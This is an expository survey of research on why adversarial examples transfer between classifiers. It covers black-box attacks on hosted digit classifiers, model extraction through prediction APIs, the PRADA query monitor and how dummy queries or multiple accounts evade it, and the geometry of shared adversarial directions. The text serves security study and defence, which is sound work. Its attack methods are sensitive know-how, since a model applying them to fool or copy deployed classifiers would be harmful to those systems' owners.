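The first hosted target was a neural network with 94.97% accuracy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained the network automatically and returned only labels. They used those labels to train two surrogates, one starting from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad. With the one-step attack and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network mislabelled 84.24% of the images crafted on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those crafted on the second. The attacker therefore didn't need images from the target's own source.

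Papernot and colleagues then had Amazon and Google train digit classifiers, which were 92.17% and 92% accurate. They again used the one-step attack with ε = 0.3. The table shows the percentage of all 10,000 altered test images that each target mislabelled, whether or not the image had fooled the surrogate. Ordinary error could account for about 8 percentage points of each figure.

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
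|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, alternating steps and sampling | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

The smallest budget, 800 queries, was enough to fool both classifiers most of the time. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives Amazon's price as $0.0001 per prediction, so 800 queries cost 8 cents.

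Choosing queries well could matter more than sending many. Against Google's classifier, the logistic regression surrogate did better with 2,000 queries than with 6,400. But each figure appears to come from a single surrogate, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### High agreement with poor transfer, and the reverse

It seems natural to judge a surrogate by how often its labels match the target's, but this can be very misleading. Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on networks that were 98% accurate on MNIST. After 102,400 queries, the surrogate's agreement with the target was 95.1%, yet only 56.2% of the altered images fooled the target. They then tuned the surrogate's training and aimed each step at a randomly chosen digit. Agreement rose by less than 3 points, to 97.9%, while the transfer rate rose to 87.7%. (They measured agreement with a score that averages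 over the classes, and transfer on altered versions of the attacker's starting images.)

On traffic signs they found the opposite. One surrogate's agreement score was only 39.6%, but every attack crafted on it fooled the target.

Ordinary test images tend to lie well inside their class, where two classifiers can agree even if their boundaries differ. An attack moves the image to where those differences can change the label. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on small pictures of clothing. They repeatedly trained copies of a network on the same labels from the target, changing only the random choices in training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images but 67.1% on images altered to fool the target.

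The surrogate's accuracy on the true labels predicts transfer better in some experiments than in others. Papernot, Jha and colleagues concluded that the two are not strongly correlated, because attacks from a traffic-sign surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as attacks from two with 71.42%. Across their nine digit surrogates, however, the correlation was about 0.88. Much of that correlation comes from the surrogates' designs. The surrogate with the same design as the target had the highest accuracy and transfer, and the three without convolutional layers had the lowest. There is no clear relationship among the other five.

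### Using the target's own type of classifier

Papernot and colleagues eventually learned from Amazon's documentation that its classifier was a logistic regression. This helps explain why the logistic regression surrogate reached 96.19% with 800 queries, while the network reached only 87.44%. The network had caught up by 6,400 queries, so choosing the right type of surrogate mainly saved queries.

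In the tests on local targets, networks matched logistic regression's labels more often than logistic regression surrogates did, so the advantage didn't come from copying labels better in the long run. But logistic regression learns faster from few examples, and its agreement with the targets levelled off after about 1,600 queries. A surrogate of the target's type also has flat boundaries like the target's, so roughly correct weights give it a roughly correct gradient.

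Google never disclosed what type of classifier it used, and the surrogates' results aren't enough to identify it. Logistic regression was the better surrogate at 800 and 2,000 queries, and the neural network was better at 6,400.

Juuti and colleagues found a similar advantage among networks. They built five designs with one to five layers and used each as a surrogate for the others. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, attacks transferred less often than when the surrogate had the target's design. A one-layer network, which is essentially logistic regression, mislabelled 99.4% of the images crafted on another one-layer network, but only about 53% of those crafted on a four-layer surrogate. A more complex surrogate usually agreed with the target at least as often, so the surrogate that best copied the target's labels was often not the best one for crafting attacks.

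If the service returns probabilities, an attacker who knows the type may be able to copy the target exactly. For a two-class logistic regression, a probability p reveals the weighted sum behind it:

log [p / (1 − p)] = w · x + b

A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns (the weights w and the constant b), so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. The equations are harder to solve with more classes, but Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues needed only about one query per unknown. They copied an Amazon classifier for 8-by-8 digit images, with 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, in 650 queries. The copy gave the same label as the target on every input they tested. An attacker with such a copy effectively has perfect knowledge and no longer depends on transfer between different models.

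Copying the same kind of classifier almost exactly from labels alone took up to 65,000 queries. The MNIST classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked had larger input images and 7,850 unknown parameters, so 800 labels were far too few to recover it, but a rough copy was good enough for the attack.

### Limits of the hosted tests

Papernot and colleagues created the Amazon and Google classifiers in their own accounts, so they chose the training data, though they couldn't see the training process. The classifiers recognized digits and weren't being used to block fraud or spam. The attacker could send any image directly, without building a working file or network packet. The changes to the images were large enough to see.

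Both hosted classifiers were easy targets. Attacks between separately trained logistic regression models had already transferred more than 94% of the time without any queries, so the 96.19% transfer rate against Amazon is about what we'd expect. The queries therefore made up for the attacker's lack of data, but may not have made the attack stronger than one from a surrogate trained on plenty of independent data. The hosted tests didn't include such a surrogate, so we can't tell from them whether mimicking the target raises the transfer rate, as Goodfellow believes.

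### Defences and query budgets

Papernot and colleagues added their altered images to the training data and had Google train a new classifier. It still misclassified 94.2% of the images altered using a new neural network surrogate after 800 queries, and 100% after 6,400.

Training a neural network on fresh attacks throughout the process worked better, if those attacks were large enough. Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained one of their own networks on attacks with ε at 0.15 and another on attacks with ε at 0.3, then attacked both with ε at 0.3. The network trained at 0.15 mislabelled 38.54% of the images crafted on a surrogate but only 10.12% of those crafted on the network itself. Training had made the network's gradient less useful to an attacker without moving the boundary far enough. The network trained at 0.3 mislabelled only 1.31% of the images crafted on a surrogate.

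A service can also look for suspicious queries. PRADA, a monitor that Juuti and colleagues built, measures how far each query lies from the closest earlier queries by the same client. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker who always takes steps of the same size produces sharp spikes in the distribution. On MNIST, PRADA detected the original attack after 120 queries, only 20 of them artificial, and raised no false alarms on simulated ordinary users.

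An attacker who knows about the monitor can hide the spikes by adding dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 useful queries would take at least 14,274 dummy ones, so the attack would need about ten times as many queries in total. But PRADA examines each client separately, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues had already pointed out that attackers could divide their queries among several accounts.

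Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed to copy a classifier by using a training method that also learns from images the target hasn't labelled. With 250 queries, their copy of a classifier for photographed house numbers agreed with the target on 96.38% of test images. Ordinary training reached 79.48% with 250 queries and 94.71% with 4,000. Although this attacker made few queries, it had all 73,257 of the target's training images, without their labels. Jagielski and colleagues didn't measure how well attacks transferred from these copies.

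An attacker can go further with small networks, recovering the weights of those with one hidden layer directly from very precise outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) aims for a copy that reproduces the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Returning less precise outputs makes a classifier harder to copy exactly, but it's a limited defence. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two or three decimal places, their attack on logistic regression became less accurate but still did far better than one that used only labels.

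## Shared adversarial directions and the distance between decision boundaries

The experiments so far measured how often attacks transfer but did not establish why. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues looked for a reason in the geometry of the input space. They counted the independent directions in which an attacker can move an input to fool a classifier, reasoning that two classifiers with many such directions are likely to share some. They also measured the distance between different classifiers' decision boundaries.

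### Counting independent directions

Many directions besides the gradient also raise the loss, though more slowly, and an attacker who is allowed a large enough perturbation can use them. Tramèr and colleagues counted orthogonal directions, which are at right angles to one another, so none is a combination of the others.

A short lemma limits how many there can be. Let g be the gradient at an input with d features, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. Take k orthogonal vectors r₁, r₂, and so on, each of length 1, that all satisfy

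g · rᵢ ≥ α‖g‖

The largest possible k is min(⌊1/α²⌋, d), where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

The upper limit comes from Pythagoras's theorem. Because each rᵢ has length 1, g · rᵢ is the gradient's component in that direction, and the squares of these components can't add up to more than ‖g‖². Each square is at least α²‖g‖², so k can't exceed 1/α². The limit can be reached by choosing the axes so that g has equal components along k of them and none along the rest. Each component is then ‖g‖/√k, which is at least α‖g‖ when k ≤ 1/α².

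If α = 0.2, then 1/α² = 25, so an attacker can find at most 25 orthogonal directions that each lie about 78 degrees from the gradient.

The value of α depends on the attack. Suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the label changes. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, a step of length ε in the direction rᵢ raises it by about ε(g · rᵢ). That is enough when g · rᵢ ≥ γ/ε, so the lemma applies with

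α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

With a gradient of length 2, a budget of 5 and a required increase of 2, α is 0.2 and there are 25 directions. Doubling the budget halves α and gives 100. (The preprint prints this ratio upside down, which would mean that a larger budget leaves fewer directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, states the bound correctly.)

Under the same linear approximation, the shortest step that changes the label has length D = γ/‖g‖. So α is D/ε, and the number of directions is (ε/D)², rounded down. The count therefore depends mostly on how large the budget ε is relative to the distance D to the boundary.

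### The counts on digits, apps and photographs

Tramèr and colleagues used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST as the surrogate and a deeper one as the target, and limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 5. They didn't know γ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the set of directions that fooled the surrogate most often. On average, 44.28 orthogonal directions per input fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. For the most vulnerable inputs, more than 200 directions fooled the surrogate.

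The table compares this search with two others. The transfer rate is based on one direction per input. It counts only inputs that both networks labelled correctly before the attack and that then fooled the surrogate.

| Networks | Search method | Transfer rate, one direction | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gradient plus curvature | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
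| Fully connected | Convex optimization | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Lemma | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | Lemma | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The curvature method found only one direction because the loss hardly curved, and the best direction orthogonal to the gradient didn't fool the surrogate. Convex optimization searched only the region around the input where the network is exactly linear. It can find smaller changes than a gradient step, but for 70% of inputs none of the directions it found fooled the target.

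Tramèr and colleagues also picked random points in the space that the lemma's directions span, again at a distance of 5. These points fooled the fully connected surrogate 99% of the time and its target 89% of the time. They fooled the convolutional surrogate 80% of the time and its target 63% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the misclassified inputs fill a dense region.

These success rates on the target are much higher than the share of single directions that transferred, which was 56% for the fully connected pair and 15% for the convolutional pair. This may be because adding the lemma's k directions in equal amounts gives back the gradient, and a mixture with random positive weights stays close to it. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cosine of the angle between the mixture and the gradient is about 0.87, compared with 0.15 for a single direction when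 k is 44. The random points may therefore have worked much like an ordinary gradient attack, and their success rates of 89% and 63% are close to the 94% and 69% in the table. Tramèr and colleagues don't explain how they weighted the mixtures, but the weights were presumably positive, since negative ones would often lead away from the boundary.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* replaces "subspace" with "cone" because a subspace must include the zero perturbation, which fools no classifier. A subspace must also include the reverse of every attack in it, and reversing an attack normally lowers the loss.

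Finding 25 orthogonal attack directions also doesn't mean that a network has 25 separate weaknesses. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points out that the gradients of a linear classifier all lie along one line. Yet by the lemma, even this classifier has 25 orthogonal attack directions when the budget is five times the distance to the boundary. All 25 exploit the same weights, and most of the movement along each one doesn't bring the input closer to the boundary.

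*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still cites a subspace of about 25 dimensions when arguing that it may be impossible to test a system against every transferred attack. But that number comes from one pair of small digit-classification networks at one perturbation budget, and the pair of convolutional networks shared only about two directions.

Tramèr and colleagues needed a different method for DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, because its features are binary. They ranked 1,000 features by their influence on a network and divided the top ones into groups of at most ten. The groups share no features, so changing one is orthogonal to changing another. For 89% of inputs, there was at least one group whose change fooled the surrogate. On average, 42 groups did, and 22 of these transferred. Changing ten random features caused no more errors than changing none.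 Tramèr and colleagues didn't check that malicious apps would remain malicious after these changes.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the lemma to the ℓ∞ norm and searched for up to 100 adversarial directions around each of 500 ImageNet photographs. On an ordinary network, it found more than 50 directions for 30% of the photographs. It also tested a network whose training data included inputs altered by one-step attacks, a method called *adversarial training*. On this network, with budgets of 10 or more on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the search found no directions for about 80% of the photographs and at least 90 for most of the others. The photographs with none may still have been vulnerable, because the search relies on the gradient and the training had distorted it. This effect is called *gradient masking*.

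### How far apart the boundaries are

To compare two boundaries, Tramèr and colleagues started at an input x and moved in a straight line until the label changed. If u is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the *minimum distance* for classifier f is the smallest positive t for which

f(x + tu) ≠ f(x)

The *inter-boundary distance* is the absolute difference between two classifiers' minimum distances along the same line.

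They measured both distances in three directions:

- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test image with a different label.
- The adversarial direction points to an attack crafted on the surrogate.
- The random direction points to a random input that the surrogate puts in a different class.

The classifiers were a logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, all trained on MNIST. Each one's boundary was closest to the input in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of classifiers, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the surrogate's boundary, whatever the direction. For example, in the legitimate direction, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the input, and the other classifiers' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it. The DREBIN classifiers showed the same pattern.

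The SVM was an exception, with boundaries much farther apart in the adversarial direction when it was the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their SVM learned to separate each digit from all the others independently. They also used Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack on SVMs, which ignores the scores of the other nine digits and so may be a poor guide to the boundary with any one of them.

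Tramèr and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training moves the boundary. With an ordinary network as the surrogate, the average minimum distance from an input to the surrogate's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64. The inter-boundary distance was 0.32 to another ordinary network and 0.63 to an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training nearly doubled the gap, but not by enough to stop transfer, because an attack would have to move only about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 units to cross both boundaries, well within the budget of 5.

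This conclusion depends on a large budget. With a budget of 2, the attack would on average just reach the ordinary target's boundary, at 1.96 units, but not the adversarially trained target's. A budget of 5 exceeds the 4 units to the logistic regression's boundary in the legitimate direction, so an attacker could often fool that classifier by moving the image straight towards a different digit. The averages also don't give a transfer rate, because they don't show how the distances vary between inputs or which boundary comes first.

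If the boundaries lie close together, a larger budget should improve transfer, as it did in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet tests. But *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that a larger budget made attacks on image classifiers stronger against the surrogate without improving transfer. Those attacks had to work on many images at once and produce one particular wrong label. The two results may be compatible, because an attack can cross the target's boundary without reaching the region for that label.

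A more basic problem is that closeness between decision boundaries in the adversarial direction is nearly the same thing as transfer. Measuring it therefore describes transfer precisely but doesn't explain why two learning algorithms put their boundaries in the same place.

The other two directions are more informative, because a successful attack doesn't require the boundaries to be close there. Some closeness in the legitimate direction is still unavoidable, because two classifiers that label both test images correctly must each change their label somewhere between those images.

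A stronger test is to push the boundaries apart and see whether transfer falls. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, trained a second network on images whose blocks had been shuffled, and another to rely less on the features most important to the original network. They report that attacks on the original network were less likely to make a second network choose the same wrong class. This fits the geometric account, but the training also changed the networks' gradients, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of gradient alignment.

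### When a shared direction must exist

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos prove that shared adversarial directions exist for simple classifiers. They call a direction adversarial if moving a correctly classified point far enough along it changes the predicted label, with no limit on the distance.

Their first theorem concerns training examples that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Let w* be the weights of the widest-margin SVM, scaled to length 1. Moving a positive example against w*, or a negative example along w*, eventually fools *every* linear classifier that separates the data.

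The proof relies on the form of the SVM's weights:

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

Here the xᵢ are training examples and the yᵢ are their labels, +1 or −1. Take any other separating classifier, with weights w and constant b. Because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero, we can add b to each term without changing the total:

w · w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w · xᵢ + b)

Each term is the classifier's score on a training example, multiplied by the correct label. The classifier gets every example right, so no term is negative and the sum is positive. Its weights therefore point at least slightly in the same direction as w*, so moving an input far enough along or against w* must change the label the classifier assigns.

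Any move longer than the SVM's own margin is enough to take the training example closest to a classifier's boundary across that boundary. Other examples can require a very long move if w is almost orthogonal to w*.

A surrogate and its target usually learn from different samples, and a second theorem covers this case. Suppose two linear classifiers each learn from n independent examples and confidently label at least a fraction 1 − ρ of them correctly. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction (reversed for the opposite class) fools both classifiers on at least

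(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

of the examples in each training set. B limits the length of the weights and R the length of the inputs. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, the theorem guarantees about 5,800 examples out of 10,000. With BR = 50, the result is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The attacker still has to find the shared direction. Charles et al. give an example of two linear classifiers that separate the same points, in which following either classifier's gradient never changes the label the other assigns. Both are vulnerable along the shared direction w*, but an attacker who only follows the surrogate's gradient would miss it.

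They also prove a result for networks with two layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If the final layer has no negative weights, the region labelled −1 is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let v be the direction from a training example in this region to one labelled +1. If some line in the direction v stayed in the region forever, convexity would force the parallel line from the −1 example to stay there too. But that line reaches the +1 example, which is outside the region. So moving far enough along v changes the label from every starting point in the region, for every such network that fits the training data.

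Linear classifiers also have convex regions, so v fools them too, but w* can fail against some of these networks. This matches the lopsided transfer between networks and SVMs in the same paper's MNIST experiment. However, the theorem is of little use for small changes. Moving the first example the full distance along v produces the second, and a classifier that labels it +1 is correct. The paper calls limiting the size of the change a natural next step.

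These theorems need simple classifiers and place no limit on the budget. (Tramèr and colleagues prove a different result about the average input of each class, and build a task on which transfer fails. The next section covers both.)

### Tests of the subspace idea, 2022 to 2026

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in up to 50 orthogonal directions, without assuming that the loss is linear. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. In most cases, the boundary also stayed close in random directions between these.

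This is better evidence for a large adversarial region than the first-order counts, and it contradicts the idea that misclassified inputs sit in isolated pockets. But Paiton and colleagues left out random directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values, and for ordinary networks this excluded up to 60% of the random directions. They also studied one network at a time, so they didn't measure whether two networks share the region.

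A large region doesn't mean that any set of 25 directions will do. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confined attacks to randomly chosen subspaces of the input. Under an ℓ2 budget, success depended on

ε √(dimensions the attacker can use / total dimensions)

A linear model predicts this relationship, and it held for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. By this formula, an attacker restricted to 25 random dimensions out of 784 with a budget of 5 does about as well as an unrestricted attacker with a budget of 0.9, which is well below the average minimum distance of 1.64 in Tramèr and colleagues' network. Their 25 directions worked because each was partly aligned with the gradient.

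Whether two networks share adversarial directions depends on the angle between their gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) estimates the overlap from the cosine of this angle. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) instead measures the fraction of all directions that lower every network's confidence at once. For two networks whose gradients are θ degrees apart, this fraction is (180 − θ)/360, so it is one half when the gradients point the same way and still one quarter when they are orthogonal.

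Networks with orthogonal gradients can share many adversarial directions, though an attacker who sees only one of the gradients doesn't know which ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of large ImageNet classifiers were almost orthogonal, even though attacks that accept any wrong label transferred between them. A linear approximation based on the surrogate's gradient alone can't explain this transfer, but the paper's plots of the classifiers' decision boundaries partly explain it.

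The most direct test of a shared subspace is in *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which attacked 24 public image classifiers with 11 methods each, producing 264 perturbations of each image. If these perturbations lay in a shared low-dimensional subspace, a few directions should account for most of the variation among them. For three CIFAR-10 photographs, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation among attacks crafted on adversarially trained networks of the same kind.

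This is weaker support than it seems, because each of those groups had only four networks and so contained 44 perturbations, which can't span more than 44 dimensions. Attacks crafted on ordinary networks were much less alike, with an average cosine of 0.04 between them, compared with 0.23 and 0.24 for the two adversarially trained groups. The low cosine gives no sign that a small subspace contains all these attacks, though it doesn't rule out a shared region, since the lemma's directions are orthogonal to one another and can all fool the same network.

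Sitawarin and colleagues' defence provides indirect evidence that transferred attacks are alike. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst of those four and 88.6% under the worst of all 264. On ImageNet, where they trained against three attacks, the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. An attacker with perfect knowledge could still reduce the defended network's accuracy to zero, so the network had learned to resist the directions that transfer from public models but not all the directions that fool it.

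## One task where transfer is guaranteed and one where it fails

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that if two classifiers are accurate on the same task and both are easy to fool directly, attacks crafted on one should transfer to the other. If this were true, hiding a classifier's parameters would give it no lasting protection, and its owner could stop transferred attacks only by making it robust to an attacker with perfect knowledge of it. They proved a limited form of the hypothesis for some tasks, then built a task on which it is false.

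### An attack that needs no surrogate

The case for the hypothesis rests on an attack that uses only labelled data. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let δ be half the difference between their average inputs:

δ = ½ (average input of class +1 − average input of class −1)

The attack moves every input a distance ε along this line, away from its own class and towards the other:

x* = x − ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖

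Since there is no surrogate, transfer here means that the same shift fools different classifiers. Lowd and Meek's spammer did something similar by choosing words more common in ordinary English than in spam.

The shift works on a linear classifier with score w · x + b because it reduces the average margin to zero. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the classifier is correct. If the two classes are equally common, b cancels and the average margin is w · δ. The shift has length ‖δ‖ and lowers every margin by exactly w · δ. Some inputs must then be on the wrong side of the boundary, unless all of them lie exactly on it. The shift is only half as long as the distance between the class averages, a distance that Tramèr and colleagues say is small in many image tasks.

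Other classifiers first compute new quantities from the input, written φ(x), and then take a weighted sum of those:

f(x) = w · φ(x) + b

A quadratic classifier uses the products of pairs of pixels. For a neural network, φ stands for every layer except the last. Researchers call these computed quantities features too, and the rest of this section uses the word in that wider sense.

The two classes also have averages in this new space, and δ_φ is half the difference between them. The shift fools the classifier if moving the input along δ also moves φ(x) along δ_φ. To check this, split the movement into two parts:

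φ(x*) − φ(x) = α δ_φ + β δ_φ^⊥

Here δ_φ^⊥ has the same length as δ_φ and is at right angles to it. The theorem says that the shift fools the classifier with non-zero probability under two conditions:

- The cosine of the angle between w and δ_φ, written Δ, is much larger than the classifier's error rate. The classifier must rely on the difference between the class averages.
- The average of −yα is at least 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · (average of |β|). The shift must carry φ(x) far enough towards the other class without too much sideways movement.

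In the second condition, the 1 cancels the average margin, and the other term allows for sideways movement that happens to help the classifier. The published term is too small. The part of w at right angles to δ_φ can be as long as √(1 − Δ²) times the length of w, so the factor (1 − Δ)/Δ should be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. With Δ at 0.51, this raises the factor from 0.96 to 1.69. The correction makes no difference for linear classifiers, because their β is zero. It could matter for nonlinear ones, but we can't check because Tramèr and colleagues don't report α or β.

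A non-zero probability is also a weak guarantee. If nine inputs have a margin of +1 and a tenth has a margin of −9, the average is zero but the classifier gets only one in ten wrong. The theorem also applies to one classifier at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that two classifiers fail on the *same* input.

### Threes, sevens and Android apps

In practice, the shift did far more damage than the theorem guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues trained four classifiers to distinguish threes from sevens in MNIST, then shifted each test image by an ℓ2 distance of 4. Some of the altered images show a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct label is still obvious.

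| Classifier | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Δ | Second condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 | 0.79 | No |

(The last column uses the published form of the condition.)

The linear classifier got 61% of the shifted images wrong and the quadratic one 49%, so their errors must overlap on at least 10% of the images. For the linear classifier and the fully connected network, the minimum overlap is 18%.

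The convolutional network resisted the attack best, even though its weights were the most closely aligned with the difference in averages. Its earlier layers didn't preserve the direction of the shift. It still misclassified 24% of the images, so a classifier that fails the theorem's conditions isn't necessarily safe.

With all ten digits, the attacker can shift each image towards the average of some other digit. An ℓ∞ version of this attack with a budget of 0.3 cut the linear classifier's accuracy to 2% and the convolutional network's to 66%.

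The same attack worked on the DREBIN Android apps, where the average of all malicious apps is probably not a valid program. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the shifted features back to zeros and ones. After rounding, the attack had changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average. Accuracy fell from over 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a neural network.

### Two pixels that a linear classifier can't use

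For the counterexample, Tramèr and colleagues again used images of threes and sevens, with a linear and a quadratic classifier that were both over 98% accurate. On the ordinary images, gradient attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4 transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time.

They then let pixels take negative values and planted a signal in two pixels at the centre of each image. In sevens the two pixels have the same sign, and in threes they have opposite signs. If each pixel is +1 or −1, there are four combinations:

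| First pixel | Second pixel | Product | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Seven |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Seven |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Three |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Three |

The product identifies the digit every time, and a quadratic classifier can use it. A linear classifier can only give the pixels separate weights, u and v. Let c be the contribution of the rest of the image, and suppose a positive score means seven. To get both kinds of seven right from these two pixels, the classifier needs

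u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0

Adding these gives c > 0. To get both kinds of three right, it needs

u − v + c < 0 and −u + v + c < 0

Adding these gives c < 0, a contradiction. No choice of weights can extract the signal, so the linear classifier has to rely on the shape of the digit.

Both classifiers are still easy to fool, but by different changes. A gradient attack on the linear classifier alters the strokes and leaves the centre pixels nearly alone, so the quadratic classifier, which uses the product of those pixels, still classifies the image correctly. Reversing the sign of one centre pixel fools the quadratic classifier but hardly affects the linear one. Tramèr and colleagues describe flipping the sign of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave the product unchanged. They report that neither attack transferred, though they give no rate, and that fooling both classifiers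 required both changes together.

The class-average shift δ also fails to capture the signal. If the four combinations are equally common, each centre pixel averages zero in both classes, so δ is zero there.

The hypothesis is therefore false in general. Two classifiers can be accurate, fragile and trained on the same images without sharing a weakness, because transfer also depends on whether they use the same features. It is unclear how often this protects a real classifier, because the signal here was artificial and perfectly reliable, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset contains a similar one. An attacker could also switch to a quadratic surrogate or use queries to copy the target.

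### Fragile patterns that different networks learn

Transfer may depend on separately trained classifiers sharing fragile features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these features are real patterns in the data, which would explain why different classifiers learn them. They call a feature f *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker's small changes to the input can make that average negative. The product of the two centre pixels is useful but non-robust, since it always matches the label until someone flips one of those pixels.

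Training rewards a classifier for using any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. Two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data are therefore likely to learn similar non-robust features, and an attack that manipulates those features will fool both.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image under that label. For example, an image that still looked like a dog might be labelled a frog. They trained new networks on these sets and tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

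| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, wrong label determined by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. If every dog in the training set is labelled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% in the last row therefore means that the network learned something useful from the alterations.

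Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer. They trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The more a design learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's attacks fooled it. Five designs are a small sample, but this is the pattern we'd expect if shared features cause transfer.

Shared features should also lead two networks to make the same mistake. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) considered only images that both networks labelled correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate after it. When such an image also fooled the target, the target usually assigned it the same wrong class as the surrogate did. But it sometimes assigned a different one, even when the two networks had the same design and started training from the same weights.

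They suggest that one image can carry fragile features of two classes, which the networks weigh differently. To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 images so that two such networks chose two different wrong classes. New networks trained on these images with either wrong label reached 50% to 59% accuracy on unaltered images, so the altered images contained useful features of both classes.

### Objections and later tests

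Two replies questioned what the relabelling experiment proves. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy when the wrong labels were random. This is less of a problem when the true class determines the wrong label, because the robust features then point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors.

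Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks contain no useful pattern. At each step, the attack pushed one network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network chose the intended wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacked images, accuracy on unmodified images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used ordinary attacks.

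Nakkiran's result shows that fragile features aren't the only cause of vulnerability, which Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted. As they pointed out in response, it also strengthens their explanation of transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the attacks that didn't transfer. It limits Wallace's objection by showing that errors alone aren't enough to teach a new network, since the first network misclassified Nakkiran's images too.

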